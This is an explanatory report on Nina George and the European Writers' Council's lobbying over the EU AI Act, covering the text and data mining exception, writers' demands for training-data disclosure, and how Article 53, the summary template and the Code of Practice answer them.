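# Nina George and the European Writers' Council's lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2023–2024

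## Nina George, the European Writers' Council and the copyright exception for data mining

Nina George is a German novelist and a long-standing campaigner for authors' rights. In 2023 and 2024 she and the European Writers' Council (EWC), a Brussels-based federation of associations of book writers and literary translators, lobbied the European Union over the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text, which according to the EWC include copyrighted books taken from piracy sites. George and the EWC wanted the Act to make developers disclose the works they train on and respect the copyright in them. The dispute behind the campaign concerned the 2019 Copyright Directive, which in some circumstances lets anyone copy a work for "text and data mining" without asking the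 author or paying.

### George and her offices

George, born in Bielefeld in 1973, has published since the early 1990s. Her best-known novel, *The Little Paris Bookshop*, has appeared in 36 languages and, according to Green European Journal's *Nina George*, made the New York Times bestseller list. She also writes thrillers and children's books with her husband, Jens J. Kramer.

George was campaigning on copyright well before ChatGPT. When she received Germany's Federal Cross of Merit, the European Writers' Council (2022) published a short biography listing the campaigns she had helped to found, beginning with "Ja zum Urheberrecht" (Yes to Copyright) in 2012. She had also advised the board of the German PEN Centre on authors' rights and sat on the copyright committee of the German Cultural Council. She became President of the EWC in 2019. In a press release that June, the European Writers'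 Council (2019) quoted her as saying that AI, digitisation, biotechnology and robotics had changed common views of ownership and responsibility.

George's title changed during the AI Act negotiations. She signed the EWC's first statement on the Act, dated 24 April 2023, as President. In early June the member associations met in Berlin and elected the Spanish writer Miguel Ángel Serrano to succeed her. George became the federation's first President of Honour and its Commissioner for Political Affairs, according to the European Writers' Council's *The EWC Elected a New Board for the Term 2023-2025* (2023). The second statement, dated 24 July, lists her last of four names, as "Commissioner", after Serrano, Vice President Maïa Bensimon and Secretary-General Nicole Pfister Fetz. She still held both newer titles in 2026, according to the European Writers' Council's *EWC Board & Team*.

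Serrano, not George, led the EWC through the decisive months of negotiation in the second half of 2023. George was not one of the seven elected board members that term. She may well have drafted much of what the federation sent to Brussels, but the signatures don't establish that, and a text signed by four officers is credited to all of them.

### The federation

The European Writers' Council began in Berlin in 1977 as the European Writers' Congress. It became a non-profit association under Belgian law in 2006 and took its present name in 2009. Its *Who We Are* describes the members as national associations and unions, including some from non-EU countries such as Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Belarus. Individual novelists belong only through a national body.

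Those national bodies run the European Writers' Council. The *EWC Statutes* (2026), the current version, give each full member one vote in an annual general assembly. The assembly sets priorities and elects an unpaid board of five to seven people for two-year terms. Board members serve as private individuals, not as representatives of their countries or home associations. The board appoints a secretary general, who handles daily business and attends meetings without a vote.

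In April 2023 the EWC counted 46 associations in 31 countries, with more than 160,000 authors among their members. Its Berlin assembly then welcomed five new members, two from France and the others from Austria, Denmark and North Macedonia. By July the EWC counted 49 associations and 220,000 writers. The totals measure how many writers the federation can claim to represent, not how many had read or endorsed a given statement.

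### What the exception allows

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to reproduce a work. Software that analyses text usually has to copy it first, if only to convert it into a uniform format, and each copy needs the author's permission unless the law provides an exception. The European Union's Copyright Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), created two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. For example, a linguist who uses software to trace the spread of a word through ten thousand novels is mining them.

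Article 3 allows universities, other research organisations and cultural heritage institutions such as libraries and museums to copy works to which they have lawful access and mine them for scientific research. They may work with private partners, but an organisation does not qualify if a company controls it and could get preferential access to the results. Rightholders can do very little to stop this mining. They may protect the security of their servers, but Article 7 makes any contract clause that forbids the mining unenforceable.

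Article 4 is the exception that matters to a company building a language model. Anyone may rely on it for what Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* calls "all imaginable purposes", including commercial ones, and may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. There are two conditions. The work must be lawfully accessible, which includes whatever a publisher has put on the open web but, on any ordinary reading, excludes a pirated e-book. The rightholder must also not have reserved the right to mine it.

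That reservation is the opt-out, which the rightholder must make expressly and "in an appropriate manner" under Article 4(3). European Union legislators explained in recital 18, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law, that the opt-out for a work on the public internet must be machine-readable, such as in metadata or the terms and conditions of a website. For other works, a contract or a plain declaration can be enough. Once a rightholder has opted out, Article 4 no longer applies and a developer needs a licence, though a university can go on mining under Article 3. A rightholder who does not opt out has in effect agreed to the mining. The EWC maintained in 2023 that the opt-out existed only in theory.

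Article 4 also brings the author no money. Because an exception removes the need for permission, the author can't charge a fee for it. Legislators sometimes make up for this with a statutory payment. Article 5 of the same directive, on digital teaching, allows member states to provide "fair compensation". Article 4 has no such clause, and under recital 17, member states should not compensate rightholders for mining. The legislators argued that harm to rightholders would be minimal because the exception covers only bodies doing scientific research. That is true of Article 3 but plainly untrue of Article 4, yet their conclusion covers the "exceptions" in the plural. An author who wants to earn something from commercial mining therefore has to opt out first and then find a developer willing to pay for a licence.

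### The three-step test

Even a use that fits the words of an exception has to pass a further check, which copyright lawyers call the three-step test. Article 7(2) of the directive applies it to both mining exceptions by reference to an earlier copyright directive from 2001. In plain words:

1. The exception must stay confined to certain special cases.
2. The use must not compete with the normal ways in which a rightholder earns money from the work.
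3. The use must not do unreasonable harm to the rightholder's legitimate interests.

A use that fails any step falls outside the exception. The linguist's use of ten thousand novels passes easily, because nobody will buy a table of word frequencies instead of a novel. A system that can write a novel is a harder case, and the EWC based its legal argument on that case.

### Does training a model count as mining?

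The directive dates from April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and its articles do not mention training generative models, which produce new text, images or sound. If copying a book for training counts as text and data mining, a developer may copy any lawfully accessible book unless the rightholder has opted out. If it doesn't, the developer needs a licence for every copyrighted book it copies, and rightholders don't have to opt out.

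The European Commission has treated AI training as data mining. In April 2023, Le Meur (2023) told a group developing a machine-readable opt-out signal about a written answer from Commissioner Thierry Breton, which Le Meur took to mean that AI developers' use of web content falls within Articles 3 and 4. This account is second-hand, but later statements agree with it. George (2023), in *11. Internationale Urheberrechtskonferenz*, reports that Tamas Szigeti, a Commission official, pointed to the Article 4 opt-out as rightholders' means of defence against illegitimate scraping at a copyright conference in Berlin in November 2023. In a letter to the French National Assembly, the European Commission (2025) called the exceptions a balanced framework and argued that the opt-out returns control to rightholders and may lead to paid licences.

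The strongest argument for this reading is the breadth of the definition. In *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, which Wolters Kluwer published in May 2023, the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais concluded that the definition covers many of the activities needed to train a generative model. Training does consist largely of computing correlations between pieces of text.

The European Writers' Council (2023), by contrast, declared in its July statement that the exceptions do not cover machine learning for generative AI and large foundation models, as models that can do many kinds of task were then called. It claimed the support of numerous other authors' federations and legal experts. It relied on the three-step test, arguing roughly that developers copy books to build products whose output competes with books and replaces the people who write them. On this argument, such copying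 conflicts with the normal exploitation of the works and harms their authors' legitimate interests, so the exception does not apply, the author's exclusive right stands, and the developer needs a licence.

That argument can be challenged on two points. A court would have to accept that harm from a model's output, perhaps years later, counts against the copying done in training. The Commission's side can also answer that an author who is free to withdraw a book suffers no unreasonable harm, though the strength of that answer depends on how well the opt-out works.

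Three months earlier, the EWC had put it differently. In its *EWC Statement on Artificial "Intelligence" based on theft* (2023), it complained that the mining rules made it "shamefully easy" for non-European companies to collect training material, and it called for reform of those rules. That complaint makes most sense if the exception does cover training. The July statement argued both that the exception does not apply and that the EU should clarify and reform it anyway. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, and a lobby that expects to lose on the first point has good reason to press the second.

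George has tended to argue from what the legislators intended. She told Tsimitakis (2026), in *Nina George*, that they had introduced the exception "without the intention of covering AI development". Her argument has good support from Axel Voss, the German MEP who steered the Copyright Directive through Parliament. By George's account, Voss said at the Berlin conference that nobody had ever discussed AI in connection with Article 4, and he doubted that companies could rely on it for machine learning. But the evidence on intention is mixed. Recital 18 mentions the use of mining to develop "new applications or technologies" and the wish to encourage innovation in the private sector. In a blog post that Le Meur passed on to his group, the think tank Open Future claimed that the drafters had foreseen exactly this kind of use.

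Many specialists have since taken positions between the two camps. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, held in an opinion (2025) that the exception can cover some operations in training a generative model but certainly not every stage from assembling a dataset to producing an output. A study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee came closer to the writers' view and found that large-scale training far exceeds what the exceptions allow, according to Jones Day's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright Calls for Overhaul* (2025). The committee still listed the lawfulness of training on copyrighted works among the key legal questions in the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). A case on Article 4 was pending before the EU's Court of Justice when the European Commission sent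 Parliament its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

### The passage of the AI Act

The AI Act was under negotiation when the dispute broke out, although it was not intended as a copyright law. An opt-out is of little use to writers who cannot find out whether anyone is using their work, as Wolters Kluwer contributor Quintais pointed out while Parliament was still drafting its position. The Act could help with this by requiring developers to disclose their training material, even if it left Article 4 unchanged.

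The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, when few people outside the field had heard of generative AI. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, settled its position in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, ten days after the EWC's Berlin assembly closed. According to Radel-Cormann (2024), in *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*, Parliament's position stressed transparency about copyright-protected content. Parliament's vote opened the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on a final text. The EWC issued its April statement before Parliament had fixed its position, and addressed its July statement to the trilogue negotiators.

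Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the finished text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2024). The Council approved it that May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which the 2023 drafts called foundation models, began to apply a year later.

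## What the writers demanded during the 2023 negotiations

At the start of 2023, the EWC and its allies mainly wanted the AI Act to require people to label AI output. By the summer they were pressing developers to disclose their training data, and in November they were fighting to keep any binding disclosure rule in the Act.

### From labels to training data

On 9 February 2023 the EWC and five other federations, representing composers, screenwriters, film directors, actors and musicians, published a *Joint statement from authors' and performers' organisations on Artificial Intelligence* (European Writers' Council, 2023). The screenwriters had started the discussion, according to the Writers Guild of Ireland's *True culture needs originals* (2023). The federations complained that developers were training on their members' works without consent, but the specific changes they requested concerned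 Article 52 of the draft Act. The Commission's version of that article required anyone who used AI to make a deep fake to disclose it. The Council wanted to exempt content in an "evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional work", and the federations wanted that exemption dropped.

Dropping it would have done little for novelists, because the Commission's wording covered images, audio and video that could pass for real, but not text. That wording is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, alongside Parliament's amendments.

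The European Writers' Council went much further in its own statement of 24 April, which George signed with five board colleagues. On training, they demanded that:

- developers prove and disclose which works they had used;
- each writer have a choice to opt in, with a working opt-out only as a stopgap;
- developers take out licences, either with individual authors or with collecting societies, which license works in bulk and share out the fees;
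- audiobook narrators give consent before anyone clones their voices, and get a share of the proceeds.

The writers wanted labels on machine-made books, press articles, translations and audiobooks. They also wanted publishers to tell authors about any use of machine translation on a text, and no copyright for machine output. Most of their demands called for new copyright law, which the AI Act's negotiators were not writing. Only disclosure and labelling could realistically go into the Act.

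Parliament included a disclosure duty in the position it adopted on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions according to the European Parliament's Legislative Observatory. Paragraph 4(c) of a new Article 28b on foundation models would require providers of generative models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". Open Future's *Towards Robust Training Data Transparency* traces this duty to demands from organisations representing copyright holders. The EWC was one of many such organisations and shares the credit with them.

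Rightholders welcomed the clause but doubted that it would work. In mid-July a coalition of European and international creators' organisations issued a joint statement. Hasbrouck (2023) quoted it at length in *Authors', Performers' And Other Creative Workers' Organisations Joint Statement*, posted to a mailing list of the web standards body W3C. The coalition argued that creators could not use the opt-out because of the "complete opacity" about which works developers were using, and that the data mining exceptions failed the three-step test. The EWC repeated the passage on the test almost word for word a week later.

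On 18 July the EWC also joined a statement by IFRRO, the international federation of collecting societies for text and images. According to the European Writers' Council's *EWC joins IFRRO statement on the AI Act proposal* (2023), IFRRO objected that the phrase "sufficiently detailed" was unclear. It wanted the Act to make clear which works a developer had used, where they had been collected and for what purpose. IFRRO also asked legislators to support opt-outs, a milder position than the EWC's call for opt-in. The same day the EWC sent its own comments and amendments to the MEPs in charge of the Act.

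In its second statement, on 24 July, the European Writers' Council (EWC) summed up its position as the "ART principle": authorisation, remuneration, transparency. Developers should ask authors for permission, pay them and disclose the use of their work. The EWC also wanted existing programs shut down immediately if developers had built them on theft. This was probably its most radical demand of the year, and no draft of the Act came close to meeting it.

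### Why disclosure mattered most

The EWC argued in July that licensing could only start once used works were trackable. Authorisation and remuneration both depend on this transparency. If a developer trains a model on a novel from a piracy site, nobody tells the novelist, who usually can't work it out from the model's output. To sue, the novelist has to show that the developer copied that particular book. To sell a licence, the novelist has to find a developer who needs one, and a collecting society that licenses thousands of books at once has to know which ones the developer used before it can share out the money. A novelist who has opted out can't check whether the developer complied.

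Legal scholars have since taken up the argument. Matulionyte (2026), in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, treats transparency about training data as at least as important as whether training is lawful. But Matulionyte counts more than forty legal actions against AI producers in the United States alone, so some rightholders have managed to sue without a European disclosure rule.

Some authors knew what to sue over because outsiders had investigated the training data. The European Writers' Council's *The success of Generative AI in the book sector* (2023), which George wrote with the translator André Hansen, describes one such case. According to George and Hansen, investigators had shown that two training collections, Books3 and The Pile, contained 190,000 titles, and this led 17 American authors, including George R. R. Martin, to sue in September 2023. The claim that authors cannot sue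 without disclosure is about right when nobody outside the company has seen the collection containing their books, but it is too strong as a general rule.

### Checking the July statement

In July the EWC made two factual claims that its own sources do not support. The first concerned Article 28b(4), which the EWC wanted to cover copyrighted works as well as data. Parliament's text already covered only training data "protected under copyright law". Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (2023) later made the opposite criticism, that the draft seemed to require developers to separate protected material from the rest.

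One sound objection to Parliament's clause was that a company could summarise its use of protected data without naming a single book. The clause also did not require proof that the use was lawful, which the EWC wanted too. Six days earlier, IFRRO had quoted the clause correctly and made the point about naming works in a statement that the EWC had joined.

The second claim was that a Stanford University study had found that none of the 12 largest providers would comply with any requirement of Article 28b(4). *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) assessed ten providers; 12 was the number of requirements. The researchers found 22 duties for foundation model providers in Parliament's text, spread well beyond Article 28b(4), and selected the 12 they could judge from public information. Two researchers independently scored each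 provider's main model from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum total of 48, and the whole team then settled the differences.

No provider got full marks, but the scores varied widely. Tech Brew (2023) reported that BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, got 36 points, Google's PaLM 2 got 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 got 25 and Meta's LLaMA got 21. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and the German company Aleph Alpha each got less than a quarter of the points. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that releases its models openly, scored 19 out of 20 on the five requirements about data and computing power, which means it fully complied with four of them.

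George and Hansen described the study more accurately in September. They still wrongly said that it covered twelve companies, and now also that it tested them on all 22 requirements, but they correctly reported that few disclosed the copyright status of their training data. The writers needed that finding, and copyright was the area where Bommasani and colleagues found the worst compliance, with most providers scoring 0 or 1. Bommasani and colleagues also judged that providers could do far better without much trouble, since a company that matched the better of OpenAI and Hugging Face on every requirement would score 42. An accurate account of the study would have helped the EWC more than the exaggerated one.

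EleutherAI's score also shows why a company might prefer not to disclose its training data. The group had compiled The Pile and published it, so outsiders could search it for pirated books. The EWC inferred from the AI companies' protests that their sources were probably not all legal. That may have been right, but companies also had other reasons for secrecy. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4's training data.

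The EWC also objected to Article 52(3a), which lifted the labelling duty where the use of AI was necessary for freedom of expression or of the arts. Parliament had extended that duty to text, but only for deep fakes in which people appear to say or do things they never said or did. The EWC called the exemption a human right for machines and wanted no exceptions, even where AI had supplied only a small part of a human author's book.

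The EWC misread the clause as granting rights to machines, when it protects people's use of AI systems. The EWC also did not take into account the next sentence of the paragraph, under which the makers of evidently creative films, video games and similar works would still have to disclose AI content, though in a way that did not spoil the work. A machine-written romance about invented characters would hardly ever have needed a label anyway, because it contains no deep fake. The draft did not include the label that the EWC had wanted for books since April.

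### The case against the opt-out

George and Hansen wrote their analysis in German for the Netzwerk Autorenrechte, a network of 16 authors' associations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The EWC published an English version on 28 September. It is closer to George's voice than anything else the EWC published that year. Its most detailed passage explains why an author could not use the opt-out in Article 4 of the Copyright Directive even if Article 4 applied to AI training, which George and Hansen doubted.

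Authors normally hand over many of their rights to a publisher by contract, so the contract would be the natural place to reserve the right to data mining. According to George and Hansen, publishers did not ask authors about this in any contract concluded up to 2022.

At the time, an author who wanted to opt out had no standard way to record this in a book's metadata. A W3C group was working on one, but its solution covered only web addresses and one e-book format, EPUB 3. A new identifier that could carry an opt-out was still being tested. George and Hansen also asked how anyone could opt out for a printed book, or for an out-of-print title that a library later digitises. For print, the directive accepts a plain declaration but does not specify where the author should send it.

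Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, could also ignore the signal. George and Hansen wrote that there was ample evidence they did, even where a website had a machine-readable notice. Some websites were evidently applying the opt-out, which is hard to reconcile with the EWC's claim in July that nobody was applying it anywhere. The EWC's complaint was better supported when it was limited to the book trade.

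George and Hansen considered it an open question whether an opt-out had any effect on works that developers had already copied. By their account, AI companies had been taking books from piracy sites since 2013, eight years before the deadline for putting the directive into national law. The opt-out hardly matters for those books, because Article 4 never covered pirated copies. Writers could not find out whether their books were among them unless developers disclosed what they had used. George and Hansen proposed voluntary, paid licensing and a "clean slate", meaning the shutdown of systems built on infringing copies.

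### Allies and critics in the autumn

On 26 September, as the trilogue entered its final stage, the EWC and 12 other federations issued the European Federation of Journalists' *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Draft AI Act* (2023). The coalition now included journalists, literary translators and voice actors, and its demands had widened accordingly. The federations wanted developers to disclose any protected works and personal data, such as recorded voices, that they had reproduced for training. They argued that neither Article 4 nor the EU's data protection law had "a slightest chance to work" without strict transparency. They complained that nobody properly enforced the opt-out, but did not repeat the EWC's argument that Article 4 has no bearing on generative AI.

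The European Writers' Council (EWC) appeared with the European federations of publishers and booksellers at the Frankfurt Book Fair on 18 October. In *For the sake of the book chain and democracy* (2023), the three federations asked for enough detail to let a rightholder assess "whether their work was used". They said that this would be technologically simple because developers already collected and organised the data, but they offered no evidence for that.

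Creative Commons, which publishes free licences for sharing creative work, disagreed. On the eve of the trilogue meeting of 24 October, it signed the *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) with Communia, an association that defends the public domain. The two groups supported more openness about all training data, not just copyrighted works. But they called an item-by-item list impractical, and unnecessary for checking whether a developer had respected opt-outs. They wanted lighter duties for small companies, non-commercial developers and open-source projects, since heavy ones might leave AI development to a few rich corporations. They also wanted to keep the data mining exceptions, which they thought struck the right balance.

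Neither side was entirely right. The name of a collection is often enough, because once a developer admits to using Books3, an author can look up the titles. A list of the websites a crawler visited would likewise let a site's owner check whether the developer had ignored an opt-out. But an author cannot learn what is in a private collection from its name, and pirated copies turn up in places where no author would think to look. Creative Commons and Communia had no solution for those cases other than the list they rejected.

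### The breakdown in November

According to the EWC, the negotiators agreed on 24 October to regulate foundation models in tiers. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that on 7 November Spain, which was chairing the Council, proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce some of the providers' duties. The talks collapsed two days later at a technical meeting, where several governments opposed any rules for foundation models and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the session two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the reversal above all to Germany, France and Italy, which were under pressure from their national AI companies.

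The EWC responded on 14 November with its *Letter of concern on the stopped negotiations* (2023), which dated the breakdown to 10 November and was signed by nine people, including George. According to the letter, the objecting governments had argued that regulation would harm European companies or put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese ones. The EWC replied that authors' rights should not be sacrificed to give start-ups a commercial advantage. It no longer sought improvements to Parliament's text; it asked the governments to return to the October compromise and warned that the whole Act was at risk without an agreement.

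The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper obtained by Reuters, whose report Inquirer Technology carried as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents that explain how a model works and what it can and cannot do. There would be no sanctions at first, though the EU could add some later if companies broke the code. The governments held that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself, and Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, argued that Europe had to regulate this way to play in "the top AI league". An earlier idea was to bind only the largest providers, most of them American, but The Decoder reported that the three governments feared this would make people trust smaller European providers less.

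Their concern had some basis. The Act would also bind American companies selling in Europe, but small companies have fewer lawyers and engineers to handle the paperwork, as Creative Commons had also argued. Aleph Alpha, one of the firms lobbying against the rules, was among the three lowest scorers in the Stanford study and would have had a lot to change. But the proposal offered nothing to authors, because a model card can describe a model's capabilities and limits without mentioning any books.

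The same 13 federations as in September responded on 23 November with the European Writers' Council's *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* (2023). They backed Parliament and the Spanish presidency against what they called "light touch self-regulation", and asked that developers prove that their training complied with EU and national law. Their new request was that the Act not mention Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, or any other mechanism that had "yet to prove" its legitimacy and effectiveness.

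The federations justified this by saying that the Act should stand the test of time. There was also a more immediate legal reason to keep Article 4 out of the Act. If the Act told AI developers to respect opt-outs under Article 4, it would imply that Article 4 covers AI training, and the EWC would find it much harder to argue that developers need a licence for every book. The EWC had asked the EU in July to clarify the exception, but by November the clarification looked likely to go against the EWC.

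### George's report from Berlin

Four days later George attended the copyright conference in Berlin and wrote about it for the German authors' alliance that had organised it. The three governments' paper was the main topic. George wrote that under the paper's proposal, AI companies would have no legal duty to disclose the content of their foundation models and would face no sanctions for violating copyright, privacy or data protection when scraping data and training models. The first point fits the Reuters account, but on the second she left out that the governments had allowed for sanctions at a later stage.

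George told the conference that she assumed developers had used at least two million book titles, which would take a person 20,000 years to read. The two million figure was an extrapolation. Two months earlier, she and Hansen had described a tenth of that number as proven, though they had mentioned another 1.2 million under investigation.

The politicians in the room were mostly sympathetic. Axel Voss thought a minimum of transparency about the works used was essential. George introduced him as the AI Act's rapporteur, the MEP who leads Parliament's work on a law, but the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2023) name Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache in that role. When the Commission's representative pointed to the opt-out as the authors' protection, Awet Tesfaiesus, a Green member of the German parliament, replied drily that she wished it worked. Thorsten Lieb of the liberal FDP, Wissing's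 party, called for enforceable rights to information and said that training was an entirely new kind of use that no exception covered.

The German government was divided. Wissing's ministry and the economy ministry had negotiated the joint paper. At the conference, a justice ministry official conceded that data mining needed to be re-examined, but insisted that any transparency duty be practicable and reasonable for companies. An official from the federal culture commissioner's office went further, calling transparency about training data decisive for protecting artists and for making it possible to discuss how to divide the revenue.

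## What Article 53 requires, compared with the demands

The political agreement of 9 December 2023 kept binding rules for general-purpose AI models in the AI Act, though their inclusion had looked doubtful a month earlier. Two of these rules, both in Article 53, concern copyright. They apply to the "provider", the company or other body that develops a model and puts it on the EU market.

### The two copyright duties

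The official wording is in the European Commission's *Article 53*. Stripped of legal phrasing, it comes to this:

- **Article 53(1)(c):** the provider must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law. In particular, it must find and obey opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, including by means of state-of-the-art technology.
- **Article 53(1)(d):** the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used to train the model. It must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

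Companies already had to obey copyright law, but the first duty adds a public enforcer. Before the Act, if a company ignored a rightholder's opt-out, the rightholder could only sue. Now the Commission can also act against a company that has no proper way of finding opt-outs.

The second duty grew out of Parliament's disclosure clause, but the final text covers all training content, not only protected works. A company therefore can't leave a text out because it is unsure who owns it.

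Of the four recitals that explain how far the duties go, recital 107, on the level of detail, matters most to an author. Under this recital, the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, but it should also be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", with due regard for trade secrets. Listing the main data collections and describing the other sources in prose would be enough. These two aims conflict, because an author enforces the copyright in a particular book, and a summary of collections may not identify individual books. The recital emerged in the last weeks of the negotiations and, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog, largely settled fears that the duty would be too demanding for providers.

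Under Recital 108, the AI Office monitors whether a provider has a policy and a summary, but does not carry out a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data. Copyright enforcement stays with the courts.

Under the European Commission's *Recital 106*, the duty to have a copyright policy applies wherever the copying took place, so that no provider gains an advantage by training under weaker copyright law. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* points out that the recital refers only to the policy. The summary of training content hardly needs such a rule, since every provider with a model on the EU market has to publish one.

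Article 53 does not extend EU copyright law itself to other countries. In a talk printed in Initiative Urheberrecht's *IU Mag #7 Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), Niklas Maamar explained that European copyright does not apply to training in the United States, even if people later use the model in Germany. Recital 106 lets the Commission ask an American provider for a copyright policy, but it does not clearly give a German novelist a claim over copies made in California.

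Article 53 exempts providers of open-source models from writing technical documentation, unless the model is among the most advanced, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". All of these providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary. Authors gain little from the technical documentation in any case. It contains information about training data, but providers give it to the authorities on request, and the authorities must keep it confidential.

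### What the template asks for

The AI Office's template came out on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) reports more than 430 responses to a first consultation and, in a later round, comments from 111 stakeholders, including developers and rightholders' organisations. How much a provider has to publish depends on where the data came from.

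| Source of the data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets that anyone can download free | Name and link of each "large" dataset; a general description of the others |
| Datasets under a commercial licence from rightholders | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
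| Websites the provider scraped | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, types of content and site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users' data | Which of the provider's services it came from, and the type of content |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it |
| Anything else, such as printed books the provider scanned | A description in prose |

Small and medium-sized companies may list fewer domains, either the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower. All providers also describe how they respected opt-outs and what they did to keep illegal content, including unauthorised copies of protected works, out of the data. They give the total amount of text only in very broad brackets. The middle bracket runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

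The template does not require providers to list individual works, though they may volunteer more information than it requires. The European Commission argued that such a list would go beyond the "summary" required by Article 53. That is a fair reading of the word and of recital 107, but it only partly serves the recital's other aim of helping copyright holders enforce their rights.

### What the Code of Practice adds

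A company can show that it meets its duties by following a code of practice. The final version dates from July 2025, according to Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025). Its copyright chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, deals with the policy duty. Signing is voluntary, but a company that stays out has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Signatories commit to:

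- keep their copyright policy in a single document and make someone responsible for it;
- respect paywalls, and keep their crawlers off websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers;
- obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers what not to collect, and other machine-readable opt-outs that are standardised or widely accepted;
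- take proportionate technical steps to stop a model from reproducing protected training content unlawfully;
- name a contact for rightholders and deal with their complaints.

A novelist can't use robots.txt to protect a novel that someone else has posted, because the website's owner controls that file. An opt-out inside the e-book file would stay with the book when it was copied, but signatories don't have to obey it until its format has become a standard or gained wide acceptance.

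The commitment on piracy sites covers only crawling, and only sites known for piracy when the crawler visits. It does not cover pirated books that a company already has or obtains in a ready-made collection. A proposal made during the drafting would have had signatories check collections they get from third parties. COMMUNIA (2025) reports that the drafters deleted it after criticism from every category of stakeholder.

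A signatory to the code can still lose a copyright case. The chapter distinguishes following the code from complying with copyright law, and leaves interpreting that law to the courts.

### Enforcement and dates

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. It can demand information, ask for access to a model, and order its provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Act gives authors no share of the fine.

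The European Commission intends to start with technical talks with providers rather than fines. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which concerns the most advanced models, calls such talks the Commission's "first tool of choice".

The duties took effect in stages:

- **2 August 2025:** providers of new models had to comply.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's enforcement powers began.
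- **2 August 2027:** providers must comply for models that were already on the market before August 2025.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments from July 2026, did not change any of the three dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, a separate category that includes some AI in machinery and other regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amended text of *Article 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) still has the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models.

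That deadline matters to writers because the models that first alarmed them came out in 2022 and 2023. The providers of those models get two extra years, and even then may leave gaps in the summary if they explain that the information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover. Providers of new models get no such allowance based on release date, even if they trained the models on an old collection of books.

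### One novelist's search

Suppose a novelist knows that her 2016 thriller has circulated on piracy sites. She wants to find out whether a company used it to train a language model that went on sale in the EU in 2026. She starts with the company's summary of its training data, which it had to publish by the day the model went on sale.

A summary that lists fiction among the training data doesn't help a writer find out whether her book was used. But if the company also names a public collection of books whose contents are known, she can search it for her title. In December 2023 Kluwer Copyright Blog expected high-level descriptions of this kind to be enough for outsiders to tell whether a company had used lawful sources.

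The template's definition of a "large" dataset makes that less likely. The company has to name a dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type used for the model. A collection of 190,000 books, the number George and Hansen had reported in 2023, would come to about 25 billion tokens, assuming 100,000 words per book and four tokens for every three words. A company that used more than roughly 850 billion tokens of public text could leave the collection unnamed and give only a general description, such as "books in English". The template's top bracket for text starts at 10 trillion tokens.

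Next she checks the list of scraped websites. A piracy site full of complete novels might rank high enough to appear if the company scraped it directly, but her own website, with two sample chapters, almost certainly wouldn't. She can ask the company about a domain that isn't on the list. The Commission recommends that companies answer in good faith, but they don't have to. Asking about a domain also won't help if the company got her novel from a private collection.

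If a novelist's publisher licensed her book to an AI company, the summary would show only that the company had licensed some text, without naming the publisher. The European Commission justified this on the grounds that the rightholders concerned are parties to the agreements. But the novelist may not be a party to her publisher's agreement, and may never have seen it.

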